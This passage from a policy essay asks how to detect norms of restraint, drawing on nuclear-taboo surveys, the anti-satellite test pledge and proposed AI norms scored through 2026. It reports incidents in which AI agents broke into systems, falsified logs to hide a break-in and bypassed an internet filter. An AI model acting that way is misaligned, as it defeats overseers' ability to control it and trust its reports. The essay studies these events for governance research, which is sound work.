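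In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a harder choice, modelled on Truman's in 1945. In their 2015 survey, a representative sample of Americans read about a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 of its soldiers, or destroy an Iranian city and force a surrender.

| Version of the Iran story | Result |
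|---|---|
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians, or invasion | 56% preferred the strike |
| Conventional strike killing 100,000 civilians, or invasion | 67% preferred the strike |
| Nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians, or invasion | 60% would approve of the strike |
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians, invasion, or a deal that spared Iran's leader | 40.3% preferred the strike, 41.1% the deal |

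In Stanford News (2017), Sagan said that the public's support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The survey figures make that hard to dispute, but they also contain some evidence of a norm against nuclear weapons. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange with critics, reports that support was 11 points lower when the strike was nuclear, although the number of dead was the same. The difference is a rough measure of aversion to the weapon itself, at least among people who had already accepted killing 100,000 civilians as a possible choice. This aversion is real but modest, and a majority still supported the nuclear strike.

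Approving of a strike is also different from preferring it. In the version with two million deaths, about 48 per cent preferred the strike to the invasion, but 60 per cent would have approved of the strike if the government had gone ahead.

The choices people were given made a larger difference than the type of weapon. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a version with a third option, a negotiated peace in which Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, would lose political power but keep his religious role and avoid trial. Support for the nuclear strike fell by about 16 points, and support for the invasion fell by about 25, from 44 per cent to 19. Many people who had seemed willing to use the bomb had only wanted to end the war quickly. Even so, two in five still chose a nuclear attack on a city over a negotiated peace, so the forced choice doesn't fully explain the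 original result.

### Changing the question

*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated the version with conventional bombs, added questions about law and morality, and let some respondents answer in their own words. According to UMass Amherst, most of those respondents rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets. More than 80 per cent of respondents agreed that armies should never attack civilians.

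The researchers also asked whether bombing the city would be legal. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that about 80 per cent of respondents knew it would be a war crime. Of those, 45 per cent chose to bomb anyway, compared with 72 per cent of those who got the question wrong. Together, these figures imply that about half of the whole sample chose to bomb. The gap between the two groups is large, but it doesn't show that knowing the law made people less willing to bomb, because people who dislike bombing cities may be more likely to guess that it is illegal.

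Neither study of Iran settles what Americans would accept in a war. Real presidents have more than two options, which favours the open question. But leaders who want a strike usually present the alternatives as hopeless, as Sagan and Valentino's original story did. The replication's results also may not carry over to the norm against nuclear use, because they concern the older and broader norm of sparing civilians.

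Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios have no real political stakes. Their own experiment used real statements Donald Trump made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election, when voters' feelings about the norm were mixed up with their feelings about him. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen's *Breaking Bad?* raises a more awkward possibility, that reading a story in which officials calmly propose a war crime could change what respondents think the rules are. The subtitle, *How Survey Experiments Prime Americans for War Crimes*, indicates that they think such stories make respondents more accepting of war crimes.

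### Other countries

A norm among states also depends on how foreigners would react. NSC 68, an American strategy document from 1950, predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war but that people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would be more likely to doubt that it was just. Schwartz (2024) tested such a prediction with surveys in the United States and India. Respondents read about possible nuclear attacks, such as one on a terrorist group's buried weapons laboratory, and Schwartz varied only which country carried out the attack.

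Survey respondents were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used nuclear weapons than when their own government did. According to a summary in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by another country. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation. The surveys therefore measured attitudes largely apart from deterrence, and the results do not look much like evidence of a taboo.

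Dill, Sagan and Valentino found similar willingness in the United States, Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), which makes it harder to argue that the 2015 survey recorded something peculiarly American. But the study leaves out the countries that would matter most to the victim of an attack. The four countries it covers all have nuclear weapons, so their publics may be more comfortable with these weapons than most of the world is.

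### What the public can show about governments

The norm against nuclear use is a rule for governments, so Carpenter's objection to judging the torture norm by American apathy applies to these surveys too. Surveys can still matter, because Tannenwald lists domestic opinion as one of three ways the taboo works, along with world opinion and leaders' own convictions. If half of Americans would back a nuclear strike in a hard war, voters could not be relied on to stop a president who wanted one, and he could not cite their opposition as his reason for holding back.

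But leaders respond to the opinion they think exists, even if they misjudge it. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of world opinion and half of American opinion opposed the administration's reliance on nuclear weapons.

Like the poll on torture, the surveys ask people what they think, not what they believe others expect. Someone can favour a nuclear strike while believing most of the world would be horrified. It would be better to ask the officials who would have to predict the answer, "How would other governments treat the United States after a nuclear strike?"

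Officials seldom take part in such surveys, but they do play war games. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of twenty-six games that American officials and military officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons whether or not the enemy had them. Deterrence alone doesn't predict reluctance towards a non-nuclear enemy, and the finding suggests that elites were more inhibited than the public in later surveys. The comparison is loose, because fifty years separate the games from the surveys and the games allowed players to talk, stall and negotiate. Players might also behave differently if real soldiers were dying.

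### Tests for other norms

The nuclear case suggests how to look for a norm elsewhere. Let B be what a state would gain by breaking the norm, R what it would lose through retaliation, P what it would lose through the precedent, and N what it would lose through others' condemnation or its leaders' own belief that the act is wrong. A state that weighs these holds back when R + P + N is greater than B. Restraint therefore shows only that N is greater than B − R − P.

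Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking a norm but lose 12 to retaliation and 2 from the precedent. It would hold back as long as N, the weight it gives the norm itself, was above −4, so its restraint is no evidence of a norm. If the victim can't retaliate, restraint means N must be above 8. If the state breaks the norm, the same calculation gives an upper limit on N. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the most useful cases are those in which breaking the norm would have brought a gain and retaliation was unlikely. Vietnam is therefore a better case than the Cuban missile crisis, and Korea in 1953 is a better one than Iraq in 1991.

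Russia's war against Ukraine shows how hard it is to find a case that clearly separates a norm of restraint from self-interest. Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons, and its serious defeats in 2022 seemed to give it a motive, yet by October 2026 it had not used any. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, but American officials warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and it was not obvious what a nuclear strike would achieve against dispersed troops. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, also made their expectations public by declaring the use or threat of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Without records from Moscow, nobody can say how much each of these factors influenced Russia's decisions.

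Reasons given in private are most useful as evidence when the speaker dislikes the norm, speaks before the outcome is known, and is talking to colleagues. The minutes of Eisenhower's meetings meet all three conditions. Later recollections are less reliable. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, but Kissinger publicly denied that the government had considered them in any concrete crisis. In 1997 McNamara insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which Tannenwald finds implausible.

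If a cabinet never discussed an option such as using nuclear weapons, researchers can't easily tell whether it thought the option unthinkable or merely unnecessary. They can learn more from options that officials wrote down and rejected with stated reasons. In September 1967, a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war in Vietnam. The last was to create a wasteland in the southern part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, which he called "virtually unthinkable".

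A disadvantage that a government accepts for the sake of restraint is good evidence of a norm if the government knew about it when it decided. In June 2025 the United States attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep under a mountain, with its heaviest conventional bombs. The target was much like the buried laboratory in the surveys, and before the attack experts had doubted that conventional bombs would destroy it. The government accepted a higher risk of failure than a nuclear strike would have carried. But not using nuclear weapons also avoided fallout, a breach with its allies and possibly a wider war, so we can't attribute its acceptance of that risk entirely to the norm.

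A state's restraint can also leave others worse off. Tannenwald argues that by setting nuclear weapons apart, the taboo has made other forms of destruction seem more acceptable. In 1991 the United States and its allies refrained from nuclear attack but wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died afterwards from disease and lack of clean water. A researcher who recorded only which weapons went unused would count the war as a success for restraint.

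## What would count as evidence of an AI forbearance norm

Historians have spent decades searching American archives for the reasons behind nuclear restraint. Anyone looking for a norm against building dangerous AI has only a few years of public statements, satellite images and leaks. With so little evidence, researchers could easily pick whatever fits the conclusion they hope for. They can guard against this by writing down in advance what they would expect to see if the norm existed and if it didn't.

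One candidate norm is that no state or company should make a bid for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

### Writing the norm down

A company could easily evade a ban on trying to build superintelligence by no longer using the word. A ban on possessing it would come too late, since others could object only once it existed. The norm therefore has to forbid some earlier act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a plausible one, which they call an intelligence recursion, where AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. In their illustration, a developer builds an AI that does research 100 times faster than a person and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development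 would take a year.

There are many arrangements between AI research that no person directs and research in which AI merely assists people. A company that kept one employee to approve the machines' plans could claim that a person was still in charge. The norm needs a threshold that two coders would apply in the same way, such as (with an invented number) "nobody may use more than 100,000 leading AI chips for AI research that no person directs". Outsiders have some chance of counting chips, but most large groups of chips do harmless work. Whether a person directs the research is a better indicator of the danger, but outsiders can hardly check it.

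The norm also has to specify whom it binds. Companies do most of the work on advanced AI, so a rule for states alone would let a government praise restraint while a company on its territory made the bid. A better draft would bind companies directly and require governments to stop any company that breaks the rule.

Exceptions matter just as much. The word "premature" in the title of one proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), implies that a right time may come. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the present standoff to last for decades either. Some people would also allow a joint international project. Governments never agreed on when to end the supposedly temporary whaling moratorium, so the draft should specify who decides when it is safe to proceed, and on what evidence.

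### Who is able and who is tempted

Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, have the chips, electricity and staff to seriously attempt to build the AI that the norm would rule out. The US and Chinese governments could also take over a company's project or start their own. Researchers should separately record support from everyone else, who have little to give up, like the states that voted to ban nuclear weapons they had never possessed.

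A state could gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a lead so great that even nuclear weapons would no longer protect its rivals. But trying to gain that lead might also end with nobody in control of the AI. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above ten per cent if they thought the alternative was defeat.

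Temptation therefore depends on what each actor believes about the risk and the prize. A leader who thinks a bid would probably destroy his own country has no reason to make one, so his restraint is not evidence of a norm. Restraint is much better evidence when the leader thinks the risk is small and the prize enormous. Researchers should look for these beliefs in budgets, internal forecasts and testimony that predate the pause, since an actor that has stopped for other reasons may exaggerate the danger afterwards.

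### What outsiders can observe

Large AI projects are hard to hide completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts. Analysts could look for a load of that size on the electricity grid. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using infrared images to detect the heat chips give off, and checking customs records for key components. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking suppliers' records. It also proposes that inspectors compare buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, a practice adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

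Most of these methods have a weakness. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might power a secret site without using the grid. Developers are also getting better at spreading training across many small sites. The computing chips can do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, work that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 32 in three years and 10 in five and a half. By one estimate, the world already has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, so a project of that size would be much harder to pick out.

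| Conduct | What outsiders can observe | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Sales and customs records; undercover purchases | Smuggling |
| Using power | Load on the grid; heat | Private generators; more efficient chips |
| Building large data centres | Satellite images; suppliers' records; inspections | Underground construction; many small sites |
| Releasing AI systems | The products themselves | Keeping the best system in-house |
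| Improving algorithms | Published papers; interviews with staff | Trade secrecy |
| Training in secret | Leaks; unexplained chips or power use | Military secrecy; small or scattered sites |

The forbidden act is harder to observe than the equipment it requires. Power measurements may help to show whether a data centre is developing AI or serving customers, but they can't show whether a person is directing the research. They also can't detect a better algorithm, which might let a developer attempt the forbidden act with far fewer chips than the threshold allows.

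Researchers mostly have to rely on people for evidence about algorithms and secret training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that states would adopt such an agreement only amid widespread concern about AI, and that whistleblowers would then be likely. This is plausible for a company whose staff can resign and talk to reporters, but less so for a military project. The Soviet biological weapons programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about fourteen years when a senior insider defected.

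Whistleblowing makes it harder to judge a norm's strength by counting breaches. When an employee risks her career to report a project she thinks is wrong, her report is evidence that some people inside the project accept the norm. As a norm grows stronger, more employees may report breaches, so the number of known breaches could rise while the true number falls.

### Coding statements

A company might say, "We are building a research assistant, not a superintelligence." This disputes how the norm applies without challenging the norm itself. A government might say, "If we don't do it, our rival will." A coder who considers consequences would treat this as a challenge to the norm's validity, even though it sounds like regret, because every competitor in a race could say the same.

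"We will stop if everyone else does" is harder to code. It expresses support for a shared rule, and such conditions are normal in Bicchieri's account of norms, but it requires nothing of the speaker while others continue. The statement deserves more weight if the speaker says what evidence would prove that the others had stopped, because the speaker could then be held to it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a useful test of the coding rules because a careless coder would count it as support for the norm. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a state's bid for AI dominance mainly on the grounds that rivals would sabotage the project, and they call a voluntary moratorium unworkable. They say that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)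 describes much the same standoff but calls the forbidden projects "norm-violating", so a keyword search would find a norm only there. Coders should ask whether the speaker thinks a bid would still be wrong if nobody could punish it.

### The first breach

Before any breach, researchers should list the governments and companies whose reactions they will record and decide how long to wait for them. After a breach, they should establish who discovered it, whether the accused denied it, pleaded for an exception or claimed a right to go ahead, and whether the project stopped. The most informative reactions will come from the violator's allies, customers and investors. Competitors matter too, since they may condemn the project and then copy it.

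VOA reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a notice would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents. The channel could produce dated admissions, which would be valuable evidence, but a breach such as a bid for superintelligence that went according to plan would not count as an incident and might never be reported.

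### Rival explanations of a pause

If a leading developer announces that it has stopped its most advanced work, the tests from the nuclear case still apply, but the rival explanations are different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would point to a norm instead |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The developer keeps trying and failing | Its own tests show that it could continue, and it stops anyway |
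| Shortage of computing power | Work resumes when chips arrive | It has enough chips and uses them for something else |
| Cost | Work resumes when investors return | It turns down money offered for the project |
| Safety incident | The pause follows an accident and ends after the repair | Developers that had no accident also stop, and stay stopped |
| Legal liability | The pause covers only places where the developer could be sued or prosecuted | It holds back where no law applies |
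| Fear of sabotage | Vulnerable projects stop and protected ones continue | Projects that nobody could disable also stop |

Some of these explanations can also be part of how a norm develops. A legislature may make developers liable because voters think a bid is wrong, in which case liability institutionalises the norm. An accident may persuade people that they need a rule. Researchers should therefore ask what caused the law, or what changed after the accident, before they rule out a norm.

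Fear of sabotage is the hardest of these to separate from a norm. Hendrycks and colleagues call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence expects to lose its security whether or not the rival can control the AI, so it has reason to sabotage the project first. It could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. States that knew this would hold back without any treaty.

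Hendrycks and colleagues say this kind of deterrence already exists between the AI superpowers. They also say that large companies are funding several projects that aim at superintelligence. If both claims are right, the threat had not prevented such attempts by early 2025. They could answer that rivals would strike only when a project came close to success. If so, the early years of a race can't show whether the deterrent works.

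Successful sabotage could even look like restraint. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realize that hackers had ruined one. It might then postpone its next system, and an observer might record the delay as a voluntary pause.

One way to tell whether a norm or fear of sabotage explains forbearance is to see what happens when a project becomes harder to attack. If a developer held back only because it feared sabotage, it should resume once it learns to spread its work over hundreds of small sites. Another way is to watch how neutral countries respond if one state wrecks another's data centre. Deterrence alone gives them no particular reason to blame the victim, so if they say the project should never have existed, they probably hold something like the norm.

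The threat of attack could also help a norm develop. Deterrence requires states to agree roughly on which projects would provoke an attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell this out and accept inspections, which would make the norm more specific. If states kept to the same limits after the threat had faded, that would be clearer evidence of a norm in its own right.

### Updating on two observations

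Bayes' rule gives a way to compare pieces of evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the norm exists. She then sees a leading developer pause. She estimates the probability of such a pause at 0.8 if there is a norm and 0.5 if there isn't, since shortages, accidents and lawsuits cause pauses too. Her new estimate is

(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.53, or about 15 per cent.

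Now suppose that she sees a different event. A state that has broken the rule admits it and stops. She puts the probability of this response at 0.5 with a norm and 0.05 without one. Starting again from 10 per cent, she gets

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 ÷ 0.095, or about 53 per cent.

She considered the admission less likely than the pause even with a norm, but it is stronger evidence of a norm because it would be so unusual without one. A state that recognised no rule would have little reason to call its own conduct a breach, and would be more likely to deny or defend the project. The admission is ten times as likely with a norm as without, while the pause is only 1.6 times as likely. She would need about five independent pauses to learn as much as she learned from one admission. If five companies stopped because of the same chip shortage, she should treat them as little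 more than one pause.

The 53 per cent estimate leaves out the evidence from the breach itself. If breaches are less common under a norm, say a 20 per cent chance each year against 60 per cent without one, the breach and the admission together raise her estimate only to 27 per cent. The 53 per cent also depends heavily on the 0.05 probability of an admission without a norm. A state that expected an attack on its data centres might confess and stop to prevent it. If that raised the probability to 0.25, the 53 per cent would fall to 18 per cent. She should therefore look into the threat of sabotage before she puts much weight on a confession.

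### The pledge against anti-satellite missile tests

All these figures are invented, so it helps to compare them with a real forbearance norm that is still young, the one against destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These missiles fly up from Earth and smash a satellite, and the debris can threaten every country's spacecraft for years. The United States, Russia, China and India have carried out such tests. China's 2007 test left more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and Russia's November 2021 test left more than 1,800.

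On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles and urged others to do the same. American officials called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Canada followed in May. On 7 December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment (*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Thirty-eight states had made it by 5 November 2024, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), which the foundation keeps updating.

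The level of support depends heavily on how it is measured. About 80 per cent of United Nations members voted for the resolution, but only about 20 per cent had made the pledge. Of the four states that had shown they could destroy a satellite this way, only the United States had done either. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) found that some governments had not pledged because they lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what the pledge would commit them to. A low number of pledges can therefore reflect a lack of expertise as well as a lack of conviction.

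The pledge is specific because it is narrow. *Space Companies Join Movement to Stop Debris-Producing ASAT Tests* explains that a state that makes it can still develop the missile and test it against an empty point in space. The state could also use the missile in a war. The Arms Control Association reports that China, Russia and several other states called the resolution "insufficient", and Sooi found that opponents wanted a binding treaty first. Their objection is worded as a demand for a stronger rule, but a government can also ask for a treaty it doesn't expect to get in order to avoid a smaller promise it would have to keep.

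The United States, at least, has little temptation to break its pledge not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It depends heavily on satellites and has not stated an intention to field a dedicated weapon of this type since the Cold War (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* adds that such missiles are of limited military use, since everyone can see who fired them and the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of a norm, because self-interest favors the same behavior.

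Russia's 2021 test still appears to be the last destructive anti-satellite test, but the gap since then is weak evidence of a norm. States carried out four such tests from 2007 to 2021. If tests came at random at that rate, there would be nearly a 30 per cent chance of seeing none between the American pledge and the end of 2026. Even without a pledge, eleven years passed between the American test in 2008 and India's in 2019.

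In late October 2026 China tested a different kind of weapon, one already in orbit that could attack another satellite with a missile or projectile, according to *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). The test reportedly left no dangerous debris. It didn't break the pledge, because China hadn't made the pledge and it doesn't cover weapons launched from orbit. The lack of debris is consistent with a norm against littering space, but also with China's interest in protecting its own satellites. A Pentagon official said the test showed that states now treat space as a place to fight, and that the United States had weapons there too. Neither country spoke as if the other had broken a norm they shared.

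Many countries can detect the tests covered by the anti-satellite pledge, and the United States gave up little by making it. After more than four years, the other three states that have carried out such tests had still not joined. A norm against bids for superintelligence would forbid something much harder to detect and perhaps far more rewarding, so it would be surprising if it took hold faster without some shock.

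### Signs to look for

The signs below count for much more when they come from actors that are able and tempted to make a bid. A norm can move through the columns faster in some rows than in others. The anti-satellite pledge, for example, is further along in specificity than in support among the states it would restrain.

| Measure | Early signs | Middle signs | Late signs | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
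| Specificity | Proposals name an act and a threshold | The leading AI states use the same definition | Rivals usually agree on which projects cross the line | Every new project falls just outside the definition |
| Concordance | States that could not make a bid support the norm | Some able actors pledge restraint, with conditions | All able actors pledge restraint, with few conditions | Able actors withdraw or add new conditions |
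| Institutionalisation | Companies adopt their own rules | National laws require reports and penalise bids | International inspectors have staff, money and access | Governments or companies drop rules once they begin to bind |
| Compliance | Pauses that have other likely explanations | An actor with enough chips and money holds back | Restraint lasts when a bid becomes cheaper or safer from attack | Unexplained chips and power use increase |
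| Violators' statements | They say the norm doesn't cover their project | They plead for an exception | They admit the breach and stop | They claim that anyone may make a bid |
| Third-party reactions | Campaigners and scientists object | The violator's rivals condemn it | Its allies and investors impose costs on it | Others stay silent or start their own bids |
| Durability | Nobody has yet tested the norm | It survives a breach by a minor actor | It survives a breach by a leading state or company | One breach leads to several more |

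## How candidate AI norms of restraint score at the end of 2026

By late 2026, three norms of restraint for AI had enough of a record to score. The first is that people should keep control of military decisions, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second is that a developer should pause when its safeguards are inadequate. The third, and most demanding, is that nobody should race to build superintelligence. Scores run from 0 to 3. A 1, 2 or 3 means early, middle or late signs that a norm is taking hold, and a 0 means no sign of this or a sign of failure.

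### Human control over military decisions

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. The official Chinese summary made the same point. The two leaders also said, more vaguely, that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment was not new for the United States, which had promised in 2022, along with Britain and France, to keep people in charge of nuclear launches.

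President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to work together against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention weapons, and it presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two men had agreed on. Xi had made much the same remark at the White House on 24 September, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

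The American version came a day after the Shenzhen meeting, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an interview to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has his exact words. (He says "SI", for "super intelligence", because the Trump administration now uses that term for AI in general.)

| Date | Record | What people must do | Which decisions | Whose commitment |
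|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | White House statement, echoed by Beijing | "Maintain human control" | The use of nuclear weapons | Both leaders |
| 19 November 2026 | Chinese readout | Keep AI under human control | None named | Xi's own words |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent on CNBC | Be "involved" | "Any military decisions that SI makes", then only "major military actions" | Both leaders, by his account |

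Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the Lima one but requires only that people be involved in them, which is weaker than control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target picked by a machine is involved in the decision, but it would be odd to say she controls it. Bessent also gave two different rules in one sentence. One requires people to be involved in "any" military decision, so a drone may not choose between two trucks by itself. The other covers only "major" actions, which would allow the drone to choose and let each government decide what counts as major.

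A nuclear strike is a major action under any interpretation, so the new wording at least overlaps with the old one. But a government that wanted to weaken the Lima commitment could now argue that the two countries had settled on involvement.

No American document supports Bessent's account. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), within hours of Xi's state visit in September, but just after the Shenzhen talks, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that Washington had yet to publish its own account of them. The following week, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge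 of military AI*, wrote that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The public evidence for the broader commitment is one minister's television interview and a general sentence from Xi that is compatible with it. Stimmer's coding rule would count it as tacit approval if China did not dispute Bessent's version. But a few days of silence is too short to count as approval, and Chinese officials may have seen no reason to correct a claim that made Xi look responsible.

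Governments are also far more tempted to break one version than the other. Hardly any government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s, comes closest to an exception. It could pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership, but even its designers left duty officers in the chain. Restraint over nuclear launches is therefore weak evidence of a norm, because leaders have always wanted to keep that decision for themselves.

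The temptation to rely on AI is strong in ordinary combat, because the side that decides faster often wins. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its opponents can. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The United States is tempted too. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

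That is consistent with what Bessent described, since a command can buy thousands of autonomous drones and still have an officer launch each operation. But it shows how little the "major" reading would forbid. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and an American commander who followed that policy would probably satisfy Bessent's rule without changing anything. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would go further to protect human accountability in war, but Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them.

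Russia is the other gap, because it did not join the American, British and French promise of 2022. When Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The pauses of 2026

Governments have said little about when a company should stop work on an AI system, so most of the evidence on pausing comes from companies. They paused work more in 2026 than in any earlier year, though one of them had just withdrawn its promise to pause.

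That company was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for what its models could do. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

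This apparent exception removes most of the rule, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If three developers are within a few months of each other, none of them has to stop, even if all three know their safeguards are inadequate. A company also has the most to lose by pausing in a close race, so the duty remains mainly where a company has the least to lose. A coder who looks at consequences would therefore record the change as a challenge to the validity of any duty to pause unilaterally.

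A few months later both Anthropic and OpenAI paused anyway. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

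On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the same pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI committed to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

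At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses fit the safety-incident explanation better than a norm. Each followed an accident at the company that paused, and the August pauses ended within weeks. If a norm were at work, developers that hadn't had an accident should also have stopped, or others should have blamed them for carrying on. Some evidence is consistent with a norm, since both companies gave something up by pausing and described the pauses as a matter of safeguards. Inability doesn't explain the pauses either, because OpenAI restarted its large run as soon as it chose to.

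The pauses are weak evidence of a norm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company that has just had a serious accident would pause 90 per cent of the time if there were a norm and 80 per cent of the time if there weren't, since it would still have leaks to fix and customers to reassure. A researcher who gives the norm a 10 per cent chance of existing should raise that to about 11 per cent after one such pause and about 12 per cent after two independent ones.

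OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. The company acted on a test result, before that model had harmed any outsider. But it may also have acted because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product, and because it was under heavy scrutiny by then. A cleaner test would be whether a company withholds a model that is dangerous because it does exactly what its users ask.

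The developer also decides what counts as "inadequate". On 1 September OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its own highest category of cybersecurity risk, and two days later it began to release the model with the most dangerous abilities restricted. OpenAI evidently considered those restrictions sufficient, but nobody outside the company had agreed beforehand on a standard for judging whether they were.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a remedy for this in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an independent evaluator would work inside the company with an employee's access while a model was still in training, and checkpoints would take effect once the model showed specified dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's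 Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei's plan also calls for coordination with other companies and between governments, which depends on people who had not agreed to it.

An outside evaluator could make the pause norm much more specific by judging whether a developer had crossed the line. But the two companies promised only to give the evaluator access, not to stop whenever the evaluator told them to.

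China has moved in a similar direction on paper. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the third version of a national AI safety framework names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let officials inspect training data and algorithms, but mainly when a company offers a service to the public. They do not give outside evaluators an ongoing presence in laboratories. A Chinese company that kept a dangerous model for its own research might escape most of these duties.

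### Calls for a slowdown

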